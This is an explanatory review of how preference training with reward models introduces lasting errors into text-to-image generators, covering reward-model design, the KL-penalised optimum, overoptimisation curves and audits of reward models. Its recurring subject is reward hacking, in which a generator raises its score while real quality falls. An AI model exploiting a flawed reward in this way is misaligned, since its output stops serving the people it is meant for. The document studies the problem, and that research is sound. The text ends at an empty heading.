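# Errors that remain in image generators trained on imperfect models of human preference

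## How image generators are trained on human preferences, and where errors enter

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned pictures, which teaches it what things look like but not which of several possible pictures a person would prefer. In a later stage, called preference training, people compare images and developers tune the generator to produce more of the kind people chose. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most of the open-weight generators on LMArena, a public leaderboard for AI models, have gone through some form of preference training.

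Preference tuning usually uses a reward model, a network that gives an image, usually together with its prompt, a score meant to predict human preference. When the score is wrong, the generator can learn the mistake. A residual error is a systematic fault in a preference-trained generator that comes from a fault in its reward and remains after training. Common examples are oversaturated colour and faces that all fit one ideal of beauty.

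Recognising a residual error requires a comparison with the base model, the generator before preference training, because base models already have plenty of faults. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked distorted or abnormal bodies in about 21% of the pictures they inspected from the open generator Stable Diffusion. Extra arms are therefore not a residual error if the base model drew them just as often, though an increase after preference training may well be one.

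### Raters choose between two cats

In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) gave their raters guidelines that include the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head" and two images generated from it. One image shows a well-drawn cat with elf ears where the horns should be. The other is blurred, with repeated parts and a badly broken structure. A rater must rank one above the other. The prompt, the two images and the recorded choice make up a preference pair.

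The ranking of the two cats depends on the rater's instructions. Wu and colleagues told their raters to place the elf-eared cat first, because their rule ranks an image with more aesthetic appeal and a sounder form above one that matches the prompt better. Raters use the match to the prompt only to decide between images that are about equally appealing. The dataset therefore records a preference for a picture without the horns that the user asked for.

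### How choices become a score

Most reward models for images rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each image has a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one image to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the elf-eared cat has a score of 1.5 and the blurred cat 0.5. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that a rater picks the elf-eared cat is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

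During training, the network scores the images, and the raters' choices are used to correct those scores. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the elf-eared cat and 1.31 if the rater picked the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over hundreds of thousands of pairs. The loss doesn't include the raters' reasons for their choices. The well-drawn cat may have won for its clean outline, but if winning images also tend to have warmer light or prettier animals, the network can base its scores on those features just as well.

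Developers vary this method slightly. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) lets people declare a tie and counts it as half a win for each image. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) has the network predict a bell curve of possible scores for each image and averages the formula over both images' curves, to soften the effect of unreliable labels. This raised accuracy modestly, from 70.6% to 72.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test pairs and from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test pairs.

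### The reward models that recur

The same few reward models appear in most studies of residual error, and their raters had rather different jobs.

LAION-Aesthetics is the simplest of these models. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a common space so that matching ones lie close together. Raters scored images individually from 1 to 10 rather than comparing them, and the highest-scoring images were mostly artwork. Wu and colleagues name two sources of these scores, AVA for photographs and Simulacra for generated images. The prompt is not an input to the model, so an attractive image of the wrong thing is not penalized. The model also helped filter Stable Diffusion's training data, so the preferences it had learned influenced some base models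 before any preference training began.

ImageReward gave raters the most detailed instructions. Xu and colleagues asked them to score each image from 1 to 7 for prompt match, fidelity and overall quality, tick boxes for problems such as abnormal bodies, and then rank the four to nine images made for a prompt. Fidelity meant that things should have their proper form, such as two legs for Spider-Man or one horn for a unicorn. Raters also had to consider harmlessness. When the criteria conflicted, fidelity and harmlessness usually took priority over prompt match, but an image that clearly matched the prompt better could rank higher if it was only slightly worse otherwise.

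PickScore was trained on choices made by people who wanted the pictures, collected through a web application in which users typed their own prompts, saw two images and chose one. The instruction, as Mannering and colleagues quote it, was "Click the image you personally prefer", with no guidance on how to judge the images. Kirstain and colleagues, who built the application, noticed that PickScore often favours a more pleasing image than plain CLIP does, sometimes even when it matches the prompt less well.

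HPSv2 was trained on Wu and colleagues' rankings, which followed the rule that decided the cat example. Many later studies use HPSv2.1, a newer release. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues asked raters to judge aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and let them decide how much weight to give each. Candidate raters first had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The HPSv3 data also include real photographs, which most earlier collections lacked.

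MPS uses one network to predict four separate ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected all four for every image: aesthetics (such as composition, light and colour), detail (including distorted faces, hands and limbs), prompt match, and an overall verdict in which personal taste could count.

The sizes below are those that the developers report.

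| Reward model | Underlying network | Human judgements | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | CLIP | 176,000 ratings of single images | raters of photographs and generated images |
| ImageReward | BLIP, a relative of CLIP | 136,892 pairs | hired annotators |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 comparisons | 4,375 users of a web application |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers |
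| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users |
| MPS | CLIP | 918,315 pairs | 170 crowd workers, three per pair |

HPSv3 belongs to a growing group of reward models built on vision-language models, which can read an image and answer questions about it. Such a model can be made to produce a score in several ways. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discard the model's ability to write, attach a new output layer to its internal state, and train that layer with the Bradley–Terry loss. They fit separate small add-ons for prompt match, artefacts (visible defects such as an extra finger) and safety. UnifiedReward instead has the model state a score directly. VQAScore uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image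 shows what the prompt describes, so it measures only prompt match.

### Four ways to use a reward

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove it in steps, often a few dozen, until a picture is left.

Reinforcement learning needs only the reward model's score. Black and colleagues treat the removal of noise as a chain of decisions. At each step, the generator uses the prompt, the step count and the current noisy picture to choose a slightly cleaner picture. The reward model scores only the finished image, and training then makes the steps on high-scoring paths more likely. This works because the probability of each small step is easy to compute exactly, while the probability of a whole image is not. A cap on the size of each update keeps one batch from changing the generator too much. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which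 penalizes the generator for moving its output distribution away from the base model's. Under such a penalty, the ideal result is the base model with each image's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward.

A reward model is a neural network, so a developer can also compute the reward's gradient, which is how the score would change with every pixel, and use it to adjust the generator's weights. In the version by Xu and colleagues, called ReFL, the generator runs through most of its forty steps, stops at a random point among roughly the last ten, and predicts the finished image directly from there. ImageReward scores that prediction, and the gradient flows back through the prediction step alone. The generator stops late because every picture scored badly up to about the fifteenth step, and only from about the thirtieth did the scores separate good pictures from poor ones.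 The researchers mixed in ordinary training on captioned pictures to slow overfitting. AlignProp and DRaFT, two methods used in later studies, work on the same principle. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) relays a hypothesis from earlier work that gradient methods exploit a reward's weak spots more readily because they have direct access to the direction in which the score rises.

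Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the generator on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen image and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the base model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it replaces r with the logarithm of a ratio, multiplied by a constant that the developer sets. The ratio is the tuned generator's probability of producing the image divided by the base model's. If the tuned generator is twice as likely as the base model to draw the elf-eared cat and half as likely to draw the blurred one, then with the constant at 1 the gap is ln 4, or 1.39, and the implied preference for elf ears is 80%. Diffusion models do not yield exact probabilities for whole images, so developers substitute a measure of how well the model removes noise from each picture. With DPO, flaws in the raters' choices pass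 directly into the generator. DPO is also subject to misfit, because the generator now has to generalise from the pairs, as the reward model did before.

Noise optimisation leaves the generator's weights alone. It raises the reward by adjusting the random noise from which a picture starts, usually in a fast generator that needs only one step. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, write out the update used by a method called ReNO:

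new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × R(image, prompt)]

Here η is the step size, K is a regularising term on the noise, R is the reward and λ sets how strongly the reward influences the update. Mannering and colleagues repeat the update twenty times per picture. Noise optimisation does not change the generator's weights, so it cannot leave a lasting fault in the generator. This also makes it useful to auditors, because changes in the picture, apart from the drift that any optimisation would cause, show what the reward favours.

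### Where the errors come from

Some errors are already present in the raters' judgements before training begins, because raters' sincere and accurately recorded choices can differ from what the developer wants. A developer who cares about prompt match but trains on rankings made under Wu and colleagues' rule will reward mismatches such as the elf ears. The same problem can arise without a written rule. Kirstain and colleagues compared images that one generator had made at different guidance scales, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. Users usually preferred a scale of 9 to a scale of 3. People generally find images made at high settings more pleasing, although these settings do worse on FID, a measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. Training on even a perfect record of those choices would therefore steer a generator away from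 photographic realism, if that is what the developer wants.

Other errors arise because the reward model misfits the judgements it learned from. Overall accuracy is a rough measure of this problem. PickScore predicts users' choices on its own test set 70.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for guessing and 68.0% for human experts who had not written the prompts. However, overall accuracy does not show whether the remaining mistakes are scattered or systematic, and a generator can learn a consistent bias only from systematic ones.

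There are ordinary reasons to expect some systematic error in reward models. HPSv2 shrinks images to 224 by 224 pixels, so a finger 20 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture ends up about four pixels wide, and a sixth finger is easily lost. Reward models also do worse on images unlike those they were trained on. In Ma and colleagues' tests, HPSv2 agreed with raters on 83.3% of pairs from its own dataset but on only 65.3% of pairs from theirs, which includes real photographs and images from newer generators. Disagreement among raters is unlikely to explain the drop, because Ma and colleagues' raters agreed with one another more often than HPSv2's did. This weakness matters a good deal in preference training, which is designed to steer the generator towards pictures that score higher than its earlier ones, and so towards kinds of pictures on which nobody has checked the score.

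Averaging the preferences of people who disagree causes errors even when every rater is sincere and the network fits the data exactly. If 60% of raters prefer vivid, poster-like pictures and 40% prefer muted ones, 60% will choose the vivid picture in any comparison between the two styles. The Bradley–Terry model will then score the vivid picture higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if every rater had the same slight preference for vivid pictures. A generator strongly optimized for the highest score will always make the vivid picture, so 40% of people will get a picture they would have rejected.

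Two of these imaginary raters, picked at random, would choose the same image only 52% of the time. Real raters agree more often. Two of Xu and colleagues' annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and for Wu and colleagues' raters the figure was 78.1%. Wu and colleagues say that their model learns an average preference, and that it is hard to tell whether differing choices reflect noise or different aesthetic standards. Their dataset does not record which rater made which choice, so no one can group the raters by taste afterward. Some projects remove disagreement earlier. Zhang and colleagues disqualified candidate raters whose answers differed strongly from the majority's. Of the pairs their own annotators judged, Ma and colleagues trained only on those where at least nine in ten agreed. Both steps make the labels cleaner but also leave fewer minority preferences in the reward model's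 training data. Pick-a-Pic, by contrast, keeps anonymous user identifiers. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit personal rewards for the 631 users with the most recorded choices, testing each on 50 choices held back from training.

### Inherited bias and reward hacking

Residual errors are of two kinds, distinguished by whether the raters would recognise the result as what they wanted. In one kind, inherited bias, the reward model accurately learned a tendency of its raters or data that the developer did not want. For example, Mannering and colleagues found that people rank images with attractive faces as better, even among real photographs, that four common reward models score these images higher, and that generators tuned on such scores produce more attractive faces.

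Reward hacking occurs when the reward score rises while quality, as judged by people, stays flat or falls. Hong and colleagues trained an open generator, Janus-Pro, with an HPS reward. The score rose, but the pictures became garish and unrealistic, with duplicated limbs and objects melting into one another. The reward model failed to penalize the duplicated limbs, so the generator could produce them while raising its score.

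A reward model that predicted its raters' choices perfectly would end reward hacking but leave the bias inherited from those choices unchanged. Developers therefore can't remove that bias by training a more accurate network on the same choices, because the network will only reproduce it more closely.

A single fault can have more than one cause. Oversaturated colour probably comes partly from raters, who seem to like somewhat heightened colour, and partly from training the generator to maximise its score, which can push saturation well past the level raters prefer.

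## Mathematical arguments for how scoring errors become image errors

If preference training found the best generator its objective allows, one could calculate exactly how much a scoring error changes the pictures. The calculation uses three numbers: how often the base model already makes the kind of picture the error favours, the size of the error in points, and the weight of the KL penalty.

### The best generator under a KL penalty

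Let c be the prompt, x an image, and p(x|c) the probability that the tuned generator produces that image for that prompt. Training with a KL penalty tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x,c) − b × KL(p, p_base)

The average is over the tuned generator's images, r is the reward model's score, and b is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[p(x|c)/p_base(x|c)] over the same images, measured in nats. It is zero when the tuned generator matches the base model, and it grows as the tuned generator makes more of the kinds of images the base model rarely made.

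Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution in a few lines. Both terms average over the same images, so they combine into a single average of r − b ln(p/p_base). Dividing by −b turns the problem into minimising the average of ln(p/p_base) − r/b. Now define a new distribution:

p*(x|c) = p_base(x|c) × exp(r(x,c)/b) / Z(c)

Dividing by Z(c), the sum of the numerator over all images, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r/b and substituting the result gives the average of ln(p/p*) minus ln Z(c). The ln Z(c) term doesn't depend on the tuned generator. The average is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best generator is therefore p*.

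Raising an image's score by the penalty weight, b, makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving b, so the value of b means little without the scale of the scores.

### From a scoring error to a share of the pictures

Z(c) is a sum over every possible image, far too many to add up, but it drops out when one compares two images for the same prompt. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, state the result for image generators:

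p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = p_base(x₁)/p_base(x₂) × exp([r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/b)

Suppose the learned reward is a true reward plus an error, r = t + e. Here t stands for what the raters prefer if the concern is a reward model that mispredicts their preferences, or for what the developer wants if the concern is inherited bias, in which case e includes the raters' unwanted tendency. Either way, the exponential splits into two factors. One depends on the difference in true reward and gives the shift the developer intended. The other is exp(d/b), where d is the difference in error between the two images, and it multiplies their odds.

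Suppose a base model oversaturates 10% of its pictures for some prompt, so the odds of an oversaturated picture are 1 to 9. People like the oversaturated and ordinary pictures equally, but the reward model adds one point for oversaturation. On the Bradley–Terry scale, it therefore predicts that 73% of people would pick the oversaturated picture, when they would actually split evenly.

| Penalty weight b | Odds multiplied by | Oversaturated share |
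|---|---|---|
| base model | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |

The scoring error is one point in every row. Relaxing the penalty to get more benefit from the reward also increases the effect of the error, because the same exponent applies to both.

People's real preferences can offset the error. If people prefer the ordinary pictures by half a point and b is 0.2, a correct reward would cut the oversaturated share from 10% to about 1%, while the faulty one would raise it to 58%. If people preferred the ordinary pictures by two points, the one-point error would not outweigh that preference, and oversaturated pictures would still become rarer.

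The base rate of an error matters just as much. If the base model draws a sixth finger in one picture in a thousand and the reward model scores such pictures one point higher, their share rises to 0.7% at b = 0.5 and to 13% at b = 0.2. He and colleagues point out that two images with equal scores keep the relative odds they had before training, even if the base model made one of them far too rarely.

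### Errors that cancel

A scoring error that is the same for every image made for a prompt doesn't change the optimal generator. Suppose a reward model overrates every picture made for a portrait prompt by three points. For that prompt, each image's term in the numerator of p* is multiplied by exp(3/b), and so is Z(c), the sum of those terms, so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any two rewards lead to the same optimal generator if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. That amount is also the part of the reward that preference pairs for a shared prompt can't determine.

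An error that depends on the image doesn't cancel when candidates for the same prompt are compared. Suppose a reward model adds three points to any picture with a face in it. For "a portrait of a sailor", nearly every candidate gets the bonus, so it makes little difference. For "a street market at noon", it favours pictures in which people look at the camera. The same error can therefore have almost no visible effect on one set of test prompts and a strong effect on another. LAION-Aesthetics scores images without the prompt, so all of its errors depend on the image.

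This cancellation largely holds in common training methods. Adding a constant to a score doesn't change how the score varies with the pixels, so it doesn't affect gradient methods. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that He and colleagues build on, scores a group of images for one prompt and subtracts the group's average, which removes any offset. It then divides by the group's standard deviation. When all the images for a prompt score nearly alike, this division magnifies small differences, including those that are pure error.

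Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trace reward hacking to differences between prompts. They scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest reachable score varied from prompt to prompt. Many training losses have the form C − r, where C is a constant and r is the score. Ba and colleagues argue that when C is above the highest score an acceptable image for a prompt can reach (the prompt's ceiling), training pushes the generator towards unacceptable images. But minimising C − r is the same as maximising r whatever the value of C, because the gradient of a constant is zero. They also assume in their proof that quality collapses once the score passes the prompt's ceiling, which is what they set out to explain. It is still plausible that prompts with low ceilings run out of real improvement sooner, in which case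 a single stopping point for the whole run would come too late for them.

### Training without a penalty

As b shrinks, the generator concentrates on fewer and fewer images. In the saturation example, a weight of 0.1 makes 99.96% of pictures oversaturated. The same happens in the earlier example, where raters split 60 to 40 between vivid and muted pictures. If the base model makes both kinds equally often, a weight of 1 reproduces the raters' split, while a weight of 0.2 gives 88% vivid pictures.

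Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that without the penalty, the optimal generator produces only top-scoring images. The only remaining constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1. They attach a multiplier m to that constraint, so the quantity to maximise becomes the sum over images of p(x)[r(x) − m], plus m. If m were below the highest score, one could raise the total without limit by putting more probability on images that score above m. If m were above the highest score, the total would be largest when every image had zero probability, and the probabilities could not add up to 1. So m equals the highest score, and every image that scores less gets probability zero. If several images tie for the top, any mixture of them is optimal.

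The proof also explains why one attempted fix failed. DRaFT, one of the gradient methods, was tested with a random 95% or more of the reward model's units switched off during training, in the hope that the generator could not exploit a reward that kept changing. But averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward, with its own highest-scoring image.

Jena and colleagues describe reward hacking as inevitable and conclude that maximisation itself causes it, whatever the quality of the reward. By reward hacking they mean loss of variety, and their conclusion holds for that but not for a rise in score without a rise in judged quality. With a perfect reward, the collapsed generator would return the same picture every time for a given prompt, but it would be the best possible picture. Bad pictures come from errors in the reward. Maximisation selects the image with the highest sum of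 true reward and error, and among an enormous number of candidates, that image is likely to have a large positive error.

### The same optimum from preference pairs

DPO skips the reward model, yet Rafailov and colleagues show that it aims at the same p*. They solve the formula for p* the other way round, to get the reward from the generator:

r(x,c) = b × ln[p*(x|c)/p_base(x|c)] + b × ln Z(c)

The Z(c) term is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves the log ratios that DPO uses in place of scores. Fitting the generator to the choices with these ratios is equivalent to fitting a reward and then finding the best generator under the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward can be written this way, apart from a harmless offset for each prompt, as long as the base model gives every image a nonzero probability.

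DPO therefore takes its bias from the preference pairs. If raters choose the more saturated of two pictures that differ only in saturation 73% of the time, the implied score gap is one point, and every row of the saturation table applies unchanged.

The equivalence assumes that the pairs determine the reward for every image, but a finite set of pairs doesn't. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected image. The generator can widen that gap by making both images less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability goes to other images, perhaps ones that no rater saw.

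### How true quality rises and then falls

The formula for p* describes the end point of optimisation. The best-known measurements of the stages before it come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality throughout training, but paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much. Instead, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy. Because the gold model could score every answer, they could measure the proxy's error at every stage.

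The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to this pattern. With s as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are:

best-of-n: gold gain = s × (α − β × s)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = s × (α − β × ln s)

Best-of-n means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constant α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, quality peaks at a distance of s = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons were barely better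 than chance.

Random noise in the proxy explains only part of the curve. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of proxy score brings on average this much true quality:

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every gain is real and the other half comes from selecting lucky noise. The real fraction is always positive, so under this account true quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, even past the point where it helps. The same could easily happen with colour saturation in pictures.

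In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later reproduced the rise and fall with open models, and repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold model's, so over-optimisation does not require a separate reward model.

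Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Moving further from the base model than the data support therefore brings no more improvement and risks a decline. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the gain slowly. HPSv3 uses more than eight times as many human judgements as ImageReward, but if the same relation held for images and nothing else differed, that would raise the achievable gain by only about 9%.

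In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the model earlier on the same curve and did not lead to a better one, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues could remove over-optimisation with the penalty alone, but only at a weight that substantially reduced performance. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached similar scores.

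The saturation example suggests one reason. A KL penalty measures how far the whole distribution has moved, and a narrow bias can spread to nearly every image without moving it very far. Raising the oversaturated share from 10% to 94% produces a KL divergence of only about 2 nats, and raising it to 100% produces 2.3. Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, for comparison, covered distances of up to about 150 nats.

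The gold-model design treats the gold model's scores as the truth by definition, so the experiments measure only how badly the proxy approximates those scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also differ from what people really intend, and that their setup leaves this out. Their curves therefore describe reward hacking. If the gold model itself gave higher scores to pretty faces, the resulting bias would count as an improvement.

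### Drift away from natural images

In the saturation example, training only changes how often the generator makes pictures that the base model could already make. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that the root cause of reward hacking is instead that the generator starts to make pictures the base model would never have made.

Han and colleagues study flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and carry each sample of noise along a path to a finished image. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and they treat that part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. In a well-trained base model, the paths end on this surface. The ideal p* would stay on it too, since a probability of zero multiplied by any exponential is still zero. But actual training adjusts the paths, and nothing forces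 the adjusted paths to end on the surface.

Han and colleagues' central theorem concerns a single training step, which slightly moves the end of a path. That movement has a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. If the right-angled part is not zero, any sufficiently small step takes the image off the surface. This condition is sufficient, and the theorem holds for any loss function, but it doesn't establish that preference training usually meets the condition. For that, they rely on an informal argument about FlowDPO, the version of DPO for flow models. Its loss rewards the generator for reconstructing chosen images well and rejected images badly. A generator can reconstruct an image badly in many ways, and most of them lead off the surface.

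In a small experiment that supports this, Han and colleagues trained a flow model on points from a known surface in three dimensions, with two bumps marked as preferred and a dip between them marked as rejected. They then tuned it on pairs of chosen and rejected points and checked where 10,000 new points fell. With FlowDPO's constant at 1, its loosest setting, 92% of the points were in the preferred regions when seen from above, but none of them lay on the surface. With the constant at 100, 88% stayed on the surface, but only 43% were in the preferred regions. Training on the chosen points alone put 94% in the preferred regions and kept 88% on the surface. In this toy case, the push away from rejected examples does seem to cause the errors.

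The evidence from real images is weaker. Han and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for legible lettering, then scored its pictures on lettering and on three measures it was not trained on. One of these, GenEval, checks whether the requested objects appear.

| Guidance scale | Generator | Lettering | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | base model | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
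| 4.5 | FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| 4.5 | chosen images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| 2.0 | base model | 0.36 | 0.53 | 5.38 | 2.78 |
| 2.0 | FlowDPO | 0.93 | 0.49 | 7.18 | 2.97 |
| 2.0 | chosen images only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 8.98 | 3.11 |

At a guidance scale of 4.5, FlowDPO improved the lettering and made everything else worse, as the theory predicts. At 2.0 it improved the lettering far more, and its HPSv3 and UnifiedReward scores also rose compared with the base model at the same setting. Han and colleagues report a loss on both measures because they compare every result with the base model at 4.5. None of these scores measures distance from the surface of natural images, so the results are compatible with drift but don't demonstrate it. Their human evaluation covered only 30 prompts and compared their own remedy, which ties the generator to the chosen images, with the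 alternatives.

Calling drift the root cause is also an overstatement. The share of oversaturated pictures can rise from 10% to 94% while every picture stays on the surface. The duplicated limbs that Hong and colleagues observed came from Janus-Pro, which has no flow to bend because it builds a picture from a sequence of discrete tokens.

The two mechanisms are less distinct than the geometry suggests. Flow models start from noise that can take any value, and a smooth flow spreads its results over the whole space too, though very thinly in most places. Real base models therefore give odd pictures a tiny probability, where the idealised surface would give them none. If a class of malformed pictures has a base probability of one in a million and b is 0.2, a scoring error of 2.8 points is enough to raise their probability under p* above one half. So even a generator that reached the exact optimum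 could produce pictures far from natural images if the reward model's errors were large enough.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the generator can take on any distribution, that the penalty is the exact KL divergence, and that training runs until no further improvement is possible. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Developers often train only a small set of added weights and stop when the pictures begin to look wrong. Jena and colleagues found that training only a small set of added weights didn't prevent a severe loss of variety, so the collapse result seems to hold even with that restriction. A run that stops early will usually show less of the error than p* would.

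The penalty is also an approximation. For diffusion models, Jena and colleagues use an upper bound on the KL divergence, which adds up the differences at each step of noise removal. The weight that works best on this bound varies between models. In their experiments, Stable Diffusion XL made good pictures at a weight of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. The expected share of oversaturated pictures therefore can't be predicted from the value of b alone.

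Methods that work at generation time depart further from the formula. Noise optimisation usually penalises unusual starting noise, but *MIRA* (2025) proves that two starting points can be close while the images they lead to are not. A penalty on the noise therefore can't replace a penalty on the images. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) analyses reward guidance, which steers each picture towards a higher score during generation. Guidance aims to sample from p*, but the usual shortcut fails to do so even when the reward is simple and exactly right. Within a cluster of similar images, the shortcut reduces variance too much. In one case it keeps about 14% of the original variance, where p* would keep a third. When two clusters are equally common and the reward is flat within each, guidance picks the better one only half the time, however large the difference in reward.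 So the sampling method produces some over-optimised pictures even without a scoring error.

A more basic limit is that the formulas assume the error is already known. Any reward r can be split into t + e in infinitely many ways, so the scores alone can't show whether people love a saturated picture or the reward model overrates it. A reward model's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its errors. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on four rewards at once, HPS was the first to cause problems, with oversaturation and stripes at step 200, while CLIP caused problems only at step 600. They had expected less accurate reward models to be more prone to hacking, yet HPS predicted human choices 73% of the time and CLIP only 60%. Finding d for a particular attribute requires giving the reward model images that differ in that attribute and in as little else as possible.

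## Audits of reward models on fixed images

An auditor can look for a reward model's scoring errors without training a generator. They score existing images with the model and compare the scores with what is already known about the images, such as people's labels, a deliberate difference between two images, or a museum's catalogue entry.

Audits are easiest to interpret when they compare closely matched images. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared portraits that differ mainly in race or gender presentation and found that scores vary with both. Mannering and colleagues used edited photographs of faces in a similar way. The audits below compare images that differ in several ways, so a gap in scores can have more than one cause.

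### Clean and defective pictures

Hong and colleagues saw malformed objects in every training run, whichever reward model they used, so they tested whether the reward models could detect such defects. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people judged clean and one that contained an artefact. For each pair, a reward model got one point if it scored the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise.

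| Scorer | What it measures | Clean higher | Tie | Defective higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | quality and prompt match | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | presence of requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
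| DeQA | image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | aesthetic appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Random guessing on every pair would score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of such tests. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range. LAION-Aesthetics and MANIQA fall below it, so they gave the defective picture the higher score more often than guessing would, though LAION-Aesthetics is close enough to the range that chance could explain its result.

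Grounding DINO is an object detector, and ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Both gave the clean and defective pictures the same score more than 70% of the time. When the scores differed, Grounding DINO was right in 78% of cases and ORM in 74%, so they mostly fail by missing the defect, as when a tennis racket with a bent frame still counts as a racket. Tied scores don't push a generator towards defects or away from them. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Grounding DINO gave both pictures a perfect 1.0, while HPS gave the clean one 0.280 and the defective one 0.299.

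The clean and defective pictures in a pair may also differ in colour and composition, so HPS may sometimes have detected a defect and still scored the picture higher for its colours. Only a comparison of the same picture with and without the defect, such as a sixth finger, could settle that. Still, although HPSv2 predicts its own raters' choices well, an HPS score did barely better than chance here. Machines can detect these defects, since Hong and colleagues reached 0.80 by asking a general vision-language model whether a picture contained artefacts, after tuning the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images.

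### Do reward models mark down detail?

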